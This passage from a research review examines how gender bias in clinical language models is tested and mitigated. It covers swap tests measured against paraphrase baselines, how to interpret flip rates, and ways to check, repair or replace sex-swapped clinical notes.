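These are changes in accuracy, which can hide flips. If a swap makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, ten answers have changed but accuracy is the same. The study also checked whether accuracy was lower for one gender by comparing patients who were originally women with those who were originally men. Most of the gaps were not significant. MedGemma was less accurate for the original women on whether to see a clinician, but it remained less accurate for them after the swap described them as men. Something in those cases other than the gender words must explain most of that gap.

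### The paraphrase test

All of these studies change details about the patient by changing the wording of a text, so either change could affect the model's output. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that a swap test can't separate the two effects unless it also measures the effect of rewording that leaves the patient the same.

The swap test used 919 diagnostic questions from medical exams, chosen after removing those in which gender was medically relevant. Swapping the gender words changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the patient's gender changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven answers that could easily be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, though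 it was only about 13 answers.

The comparison works as follows:

1. A program swaps the gender words and counts the share of tokens that changed. In one Reddit post of 58 tokens, changing "28F" to "28M" alters one token, or 1.7%.
2. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rewords the original. It must keep the meaning and change about the same share of tokens. In the Reddit post, "somewhat intense" became "fairly intense". If the share is wrong, the program asks again, up to 50 times.
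3. The model under test answers the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
4. For each case, the researchers measure how far the swap moved the answer and how far the paraphrase moved it, then subtract the second from the first.
5. A statistical test shows whether the average difference is greater than zero.

In symbols, the difference for case $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p'_i) - d(p_i, p''_i)$$

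where $p_i$ is the original text, $p'_i$ the swapped version, $p''_i$ the paraphrase, and $d$ the distance between the model's answers to two texts. The simplest $d$ is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues prefer distances based on the probabilities that the model gives to each answer, which also register shifts too small to cause a flip.

It is important to compare an attribute swap with a paraphrase that changes about as much text. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of triage cases, 6% of a small Llama model's answers about managing at home changed. When they paraphrased 60%, 14% changed. Comparing a heavy rewrite with a light paraphrase would therefore make the model look biased, while too heavy a paraphrase could hide a real effect of the swap.

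They then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset from the group that later ran the comparison with physicians. According to Yang and colleagues, the original study reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than human experts. The reanalysis used 100 cases and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of rewrite, three triage questions, five measures and two Llama models. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase. All five involved the more emotional style and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

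Running the same text repeatedly, as *EQUITRIAGE* did with Gemini, would not have been enough to reach this result. Of the 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model, 14 changed the answers by more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 failed the paraphrase test. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not fully explain the difference. Still, a low noise level on identical text doesn't rule out sensitivity to small edits. Gemini's 0.4% noise level shows that something in the text or the service causes its flips, but that could be something other than gender.

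### Can the paraphrase test find real bias?

A test that rarely finds an effect may be too strict, so Yang and colleagues first tried theirs on a question whose answer should depend on gender: "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrase did.

In a harder check, the model had to classify 4,472 biographies from the Bias in Bios collection as belonging to professors or nurses. For Qwen3-32B, swapping gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.49. A shift of that size would cut a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. It rarely changed the answer because most biographies made the job obvious.

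The method can therefore detect a small bias when there are thousands of examples. It has much less power with the 100 cases in MedPerturb, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the models ignore gender. The paraphrases may also be too strict a comparison. In a medical text, a slight rewording can change how severe a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems, which may give the model good reason to change its answer.

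The main gap is that the tests on the exam questions and MedPerturb measured how far the answers moved but not the direction, that is, whether women or men did worse. If a swap and a paraphrase each changed 12% of triage levels, but the swap usually lowered the urgency assigned to women while the paraphrase had no consistent effect, a comparison of flip rates would show no difference between them. DeepSeek's results in *EQUITRIAGE* look much like this, with nearly equal flip rates on swapped and identical text but very different ratios. Yang and colleagues measured direction in the biographies, and the same analysis would be useful for triage.

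### Reading a flip rate

A high flip rate shows that a model's answers change easily. This is a problem for patients even if gender is not the cause, because nobody should get a different diagnosis for writing "fairly" instead of "somewhat". But training on gender swaps targets only one cause of instability, so a model whose answers change with almost any edit needs a broader fix.

Some flips are medically right. A 25-year-old woman who faints with abdominal pain could have a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding, so a triage nurse may have good reason to see her before a man with the same record. *EQUITRIAGE* excludes complaints about pregnancy, but it can't exclude every complaint that might turn out to involve one. The ideal flip rate for a set of cases may therefore be above zero, and someone has to identify the question pairs whose ideal answers differ, as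 Pfohl and colleagues did. The risk of pregnancy complications doesn't justify DeepSeek's flips on abdominal pain, which went against women by 2.41 to 1.

A flip rate of zero can be a bad result for the same reason, as when a model applies the women's haemoglobin range to everyone. A model that sends every patient to the emergency department will also score zero, because flip rates measure whether answers are consistent, not whether they are right. As with Sogancioglu and colleagues' notes, a man's record with the gender words changed can't show how well a model works for real women.

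### What a sound test reports

A reader should be able to find at least the following in a report on a swap test:

- **The pairs:** how many cases the researchers excluded and why, and who decided that the remaining pairs should get the same answer.
- **Two baselines:** how often each model's answer changes when the text is identical, and how often it changes after a paraphrase of matching size.
- **Direction and size:** how many changes go against women and how many against men, and how large they are. A move from level 2 to level 4 matters more than a move from 3 to 4.
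- **Results by complaint:** an overall average would have hidden much of the bias that DeepSeek showed on chest pain.
- **Accuracy on real patients:** separate results for women and men, measured against a better standard than the model's own consistency.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports both the direction and size of changes in triage level. The researchers added a line about race, language, insurance or another circumstance to children's triage cases. They separately counted shifts to a less urgent level, shifts to a more urgent level, and shifts of more than one level. They didn't test sex.

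Their study also shows why a test of training on swapped text needs a control model trained without it. The added lines changed 16.02% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B. After Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on triage cases with nurses' ratings, the lines changed only 5.27%, even though this training included no swapped text.

A developer who had trained a model on swapped cases could easily have credited the swaps with a similar fall. Comparing the model with a control trained on unswapped text, as Görge and colleagues did, would guard against that mistake. Successful swapping should reduce unjustified gender-related changes in the model's output by more than ordinary training does, and leave the model able to use a patient's sex where it is medically relevant.

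## How can clinical swaps be checked, repaired or replaced?

To avoid impossible notes, developers can leave out the ones that don't swap well, check the swapped notes with software, or ask clinicians to review them. Instead of swapping, they can delete gendered language or generate new patients of the required sex. None of the studies below trained a model on repaired sex-swapped hospital notes, so the evidence for using these options in training is indirect.

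### Leaving out some notes and rewriting the rest

Sam Rickman took this approach in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), which tested whether models summarise care records differently for men and women. The records covered 3,046 older people in the care of a London local authority. Social workers had written a short description of each person's needs, and 2,030 of the descriptions had at least 200 words.

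Rickman removed duplicates and texts of more than 500 words, which were too long for the available computer. Rickman also removed texts whose situations would not be comparable if the pronouns were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a past mastectomy. Llama 3 then copied out each remaining text, correcting its spelling and punctuation, and wrote a second version with the other gender. In one example, "an older lady" with dementia became "an older gentleman". Finally, a program rejected any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or the number of words per sentence, ignoring gendered words.

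This left 617 pairs, or 30% of the 2,030 portraits. Four models summarised both versions of each portrait at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or word use. Those from the older models BART and T5 showed some, and those from Google's Gemma showed the most. The table counts words in Gemma's summaries. Both versions of the input used the health terms equally often, so the differences come from Gemma.

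| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. Gemma was therefore mostly omitting women's problems rather than inventing men's. Councils allocate care according to need, so a vaguer summary could mean less help.

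Rickman also tested three sentiment programs on the male and female versions of the original texts and excluded one that scored the two versions differently. That program's bias could otherwise have looked like bias in the summaries.

The method's final check counts words, so it would accept a text about a man with a hysterectomy. Only the earlier exclusions guard against such errors. Llama 3 also prepared the texts on which it was later tested, so its clean result would be more convincing if it were repeated with a different rewriter.

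The main drawback of exclusion is that any bias in the excluded conditions goes unaddressed. The study can't show how Gemma summarises the notes of women who have had a mastectomy. A developer could keep such notes unswapped in the training data, but then a note that wrongly attributes a woman's endometriosis pain to anxiety would remain unchanged. Deleting the notes would leave the model with less information about these patients. Rickman points out that longer texts are more likely to contain references that can't be swapped cleanly, so the losses could be larger for full hospital records.

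Rewriting can also introduce errors. Gourabathina and colleagues prompted the model to exchange "mother" and "father" along with the patient's pronouns. That prompt would give Mr Jones a father with breast cancer, just as the word list did. A better prompt would limit the changes to words that refer to the patient.

### Changing the medical content as well

A more ambitious repair lets the rewriter change the medical facts to fit the new patient. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for drugs that doctors rarely prescribe. Its records are lists of diagnoses, procedures and medications from MIMIC-III and a later version of the database. A language model reads the records of several patients who never received a given drug and picks the patient most likely to need it. It then adjusts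 the rest of that patient's record to match the drug.

To guide the changes, the program gives the model a list of items that often accompany the drug. It finds them by calculating the relative risk of each item $c$ for a drug $m$:

$$\text{relative risk}(c, m) = \frac{P(c \mid m)}{P(c \mid \text{not } m)}$$

If a diagnosis appears in 30% of hospital stays with a drug and 3% of those without it, the relative risk is 10. The complete system, which also has other new parts, predicted rare drugs up to 30.9% better than the strongest alternative.

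The same calculation could guide swapping a patient's sex. Hysterectomy has a relative risk close to zero for men, so the rewriter would remove it from Mr Jones's record. But the result would be an invented patient with no known outcome, so a developer predicting heart disease would have no correct answer to train the model on. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem because the drug they add is itself the answer the model has to learn.

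### Checking by program

Some impossible combinations are easy to count. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, proposed a measure called clinical knowledge violation. It works in three steps:

1. Find the diagnosis codes that the real data contain for only one sex.
2. Take the three most common of these codes for each sex.
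3. Calculate the odds of each code appearing in synthetic records of the other sex, and average the six results.

Five models that generate artificial patient records were tested using real data from 188,743 patients in Washington state and 20,499 in Tennessee. Every model produced some violations. In the worst example, more than half of one model's prostate cancer records belonged to women.

The study also included a simple baseline that draws each item at random according to how common it is in the real data. This baseline reproduced the overall frequencies best but was among the worst for violations. A data set can therefore have the right numbers of women and prostate cancers but still record prostate cancer in women.

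If hysterectomy were among the chosen codes, the measure would show that half of the hysterectomy patients in the swapped records had become men. With only three codes per sex, it would miss rarer errors. It also checks only diagnosis codes, so it would miss the haemoglobin range in the text of Mr Jones's note. A single real record of a pregnant man would remove pregnancy from the list of one-sex codes, which allows for the exception but weakens the check. A developer could use a longer list and apply it only to the swapped copies, so that the program never deletes a real transgender patient's record.

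Yan and colleagues say editing the records after they are generated can fix only part of the problem. They suggest penalising violations during the generator's training.

Language models can read the whole note, but they may answer a different question from the developer's. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different answer correct. A model acting as judge rated each change from 1 (impossible) to 5 (common). One case described a 24-year-old man with long-lasting diarrhoea and patches of inflammation in his bowel. GPT-4o mini proposed changing the patient to a woman, and the judge rated this change 5.

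The researchers still counted the attempt as invalid because the correct answer stayed the same. The judge's score was reasonable, since nothing in the case depended on the patient's sex. This swap would be ideal for counterfactual data augmentation because the patient is believable and the label doesn't change. In this study, "invalid" means that the change did not produce a new answer, so the 75% failure rate doesn't measure how often swaps are medically impossible.

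None of the 672 invalid attempts received the label "implausible". The models may rarely have proposed impossible changes, or the judge may rarely have noticed them. Purkayastha and colleagues did not have clinicians check the ratings, so it is unclear which explanation is right. A separate part of the experiment shows that obvious faults can get through an automated process. The program added a fixed opening to each case, and one case introduced a 45-year-old white man but then described a 25-year-old woman. A second judge, which had not been asked whether the case made sense, reported only possible stereotyping in the model's answer.

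Another automatic method compares a note with a list of facts. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), a language model checks each generated note against the patient's details and medical history, and corrects anything missing or altered. The corrected note can then go through further checks. Comparing the note with the list would reveal that a rewriter had dropped Mrs Jones's fibroids. But if the list itself said Mr Jones had had a hysterectomy, a note repeating that would match the list and pass.

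Filtering by a model's own uncertainty is weaker still, although it can make the training text more fluent. The filter that Parihar and colleagues use checks whether a model can interpret a sentence clearly, but not whether the sentence is true. It would probably keep the false statement "He had a hysterectomy in 2019", and it could discard "G2P2", which is true of Mrs Jones, because a general model might interpret it in several ways.

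### Asking clinicians

Clinicians can judge things that these programs can't, but only if they are asked the right question. A reviewer might check whether the program changed the intended words, whether the resulting patient could exist, or whether the swap changed the correct answer.

*DeVisE* (2025) created 166,731 altered hospital notes by changing one detail at a time, such as age, gender or blood pressure. A manual check found errors in about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted from the notes, and none in the demographic details, which came from the hospital database. The researchers corrected all the errors by hand. Taking the patient's sex from a database field is more reliable than having a model infer it, but even a perfect replacement can produce a note that says a man has had a hysterectomy.

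*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* reports that graders compared pairs of questions that differed in some aspect of the patient's identity, and judged that both questions should have the same answer in 91% of pairs (95% confidence interval 87% to 95%). If a developer always copied the original answer to the swapped question, roughly 9 in 100 copied answers would be doubtful. The figure combines several kinds of identity and covers one field of medicine, so the share could be quite different for swaps of sex in gynaecology or cardiology.

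Reviewers can also mark the parts of a text that a program must not change. For *MEDEQUALQA*, physicians reviewed 2,000 medical questions and marked the shortest phrases that decide the answer, such as "prolonged labor". The researchers used these marks to test the effect of removing the phrases. A developer could also use them to reject any rewrite that alters a marked phrase.

Checking 10,000 swapped notes at three minutes each would take one clinician 500 hours. Checking a random sample is faster but leaves some doubt. If a clinician finds no faults in 200 notes, the true fault rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 notes in 10,000. It makes sense to have a program find notes with sex-linked content for clinicians to read first. They should also read some notes that look ordinary, because a believable note can still have the wrong label.

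### Removing gendered language

Deleting words, unlike swapping them, can't produce a record of a man with a hysterectomy, but it can remove useful information. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) tested how much text could be deleted before a model stopped recognising diseases.

They used two collections: MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 intensive-care patients, and about 1,300 documents from a competition on removing personal details from notes. First, they ranked all the words in notes about women by frequency, and did the same for notes about men. Each word $w$ received a score based on its two ranks, $r_{w,f}$ and $r_{w,m}$:

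$$\delta_w \propto \left| \frac{1}{r_{w,f}^{1/3}} - \frac{1}{r_{w,m}^{1/3}} \right|^{3/4}$$

"Wife" ranks about 5,545th in notes about women and 245th in notes about men, so it scores about 0.18. "Cervical" has almost the same rank in both, probably because it also refers to the neck, and scores below 0.001. The program deletes the highest-scoring words first, until it has removed a chosen share of the total difference. Pronouns and family words score highly, but so do "prostate", "hypothyroidism" and "osteoporosis".

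Minot and colleagues then trained one classifier to predict the patient's gender and others to detect the ten most common conditions in MIMIC-III. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Share of the difference removed | Gender classifier | Condition classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.9 | 0.23 to 0.67, depending on the condition |
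| 10% (268 words) | About 0.2 | Little change |
| 20% to 60% | Slow further decline | Little change for most conditions |
| 70% to 80% | About 0 | Most lose 5% to 40% of their score |

Removing 268 words hid most of the gender information and barely affected disease detection. Removing all of it made detection considerably worse, and a classifier that started at 0.50 would typically end up between 0.30 and 0.48. The classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power, perhaps because these infections differ between the sexes, although it had performed poorly from the start.

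On the smaller collection, deleting a shorter, hand-picked list of 20 obvious gender words reduced a BERT gender classifier's score from 0.94 to −0.06 after one pass through the training data. This drop was misleading, because after ten passes the classifier had learned to use other clues and its score was back at 0.88. The result for the 268 words could also depend on how long the classifier was trained.

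Minot and colleagues deleted the words before splitting the notes into training and test sets, so the classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of text. This avoids the mismatch that made neutralised training notes backfire in Sogancioglu and colleagues' study of psychiatric conditions.

The experiment measured whether a model could detect gender, not whether it treated men and women more fairly. The researchers also removed numbers from the notes, so the results don't apply to laboratory values. Deletion also leaves gaps in the text. Mrs Jones's note might read "had a in 2019 for fibroids", which is no use for teaching a model to write.

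### Choosing the sex of generated patients

Developers who need new text can specify the patient's sex before a model writes the case. Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, tested this in French. They fine-tuned seven open models on 2,048 real clinical cases, 51% of them about men. The models then wrote cases for ten disorders from prompts that specified a man, a woman or no gender. Each model wrote 100 cases for each disorder and type of prompt, which made 21,000 in total. A program identified the patient's gender from French grammar and agreed with a human reader on 98% of a sample of 350 cases.

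When prompts didn't specify a gender, the models wrote about men 64.4% of the time and women 33.5%. The remaining cases were neutral or unclear. The table shows how this varied, counting only cases with a clear gender. The last column gives the share of gendered prompts that the models failed to follow.

| Disorder | Real share of men | Share of men with neutral prompts | Gendered prompts not followed |
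|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 60% | 89% | 7.7% |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 47% | 87% | 11.8% |
| Depression | 33% | 64% | 7.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 100% | 89% | 16.7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.7% | 11% | 23.8% |

Krieger and colleagues found a similar excess of men in heart cases written by GPT-4. The sex ratio is often most accurate for diseases that usually affect only one sex. Four of the seven models that Huang and colleagues tested made significant errors in the sex ratio for all 20 diseases except preeclampsia and prostate cancer. Specifying the patient's sex is therefore most useful for diseases that affect both sexes.

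Gendered prompts produced text of the requested gender about 88% of the time. Because the failures were nearly equal in both directions, equal numbers of male and female prompts would give about 49% of each, with the gender unclear in the rest. Other targets need some adjustment because, at the average failure rates, asking for 66% women, the real figure for depression, would produce about 62%. A developer could have the model try again whenever the gender in the text doesn't match the prompt.

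Ducel and colleagues recommend specifying the patient's gender, but don't consider either an equal split or the recorded proportions always right. An equal split ignores biology, while the records may reflect missed diagnoses, such as heart attacks in women. They also warn that overriding a prompt can do harm by implying a man can't have breast cancer or a transgender woman can't have prostate cancer.

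A correct sex ratio doesn't guarantee that the cases make sense. No medical expert checked the texts, and Ducel and colleagues noticed a case that described a patient who had just given birth as a "virgin". The prompts also list findings that each case must include, so the developer still has to choose findings that suit the patient. The researchers didn't train another model on the finished cases, so the study doesn't show whether controlling the sex ratio would make such a model less biased.

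### Matching the option to the task

None of these studies compares the options directly, so the table below rests on reasoning from the separate results.

| Task | Reasonable starting point | Most important check |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that finds facts stated in a note | Swap ordinary notes and keep those with sex-linked content as written | The label still matches the text |
| Classifier that predicts a diagnosis or outcome | Use the original notes unless there is good evidence that the label survives a swap | Accuracy for real women and real men |
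| Model that writes clinical text | Specify each patient's sex and set the proportions separately for each condition | A clinician finds the cases medically possible |
| Set of pairs for a swap test | Leave out cases that don't swap well and have a language model rewrite the rest | Clinicians agree that both versions should get the same answer |

Wrong labels harm a classifier more than clinically impossible notes do, so checking labels is the best use of review time. When sex is irrelevant to the answer, a hospital could instead remove a few hundred gendered words from the training notes, as long as it also removes them from incoming notes.

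Medical plausibility matters most when the text will train a generator. Generating a woman's case from scratch is safer than converting a man's, because the model can produce a history that fits her. Deleting words is unsuitable for this use because the generator would learn to omit them.

Excluding conditions does the least harm in a test set, where the aim is to find pairs that should get the same answer. The excluded conditions still need their own test. For example, clinicians could compare a model's summaries of real mastectomy patients with the original notes and record which health problems the summaries omit.
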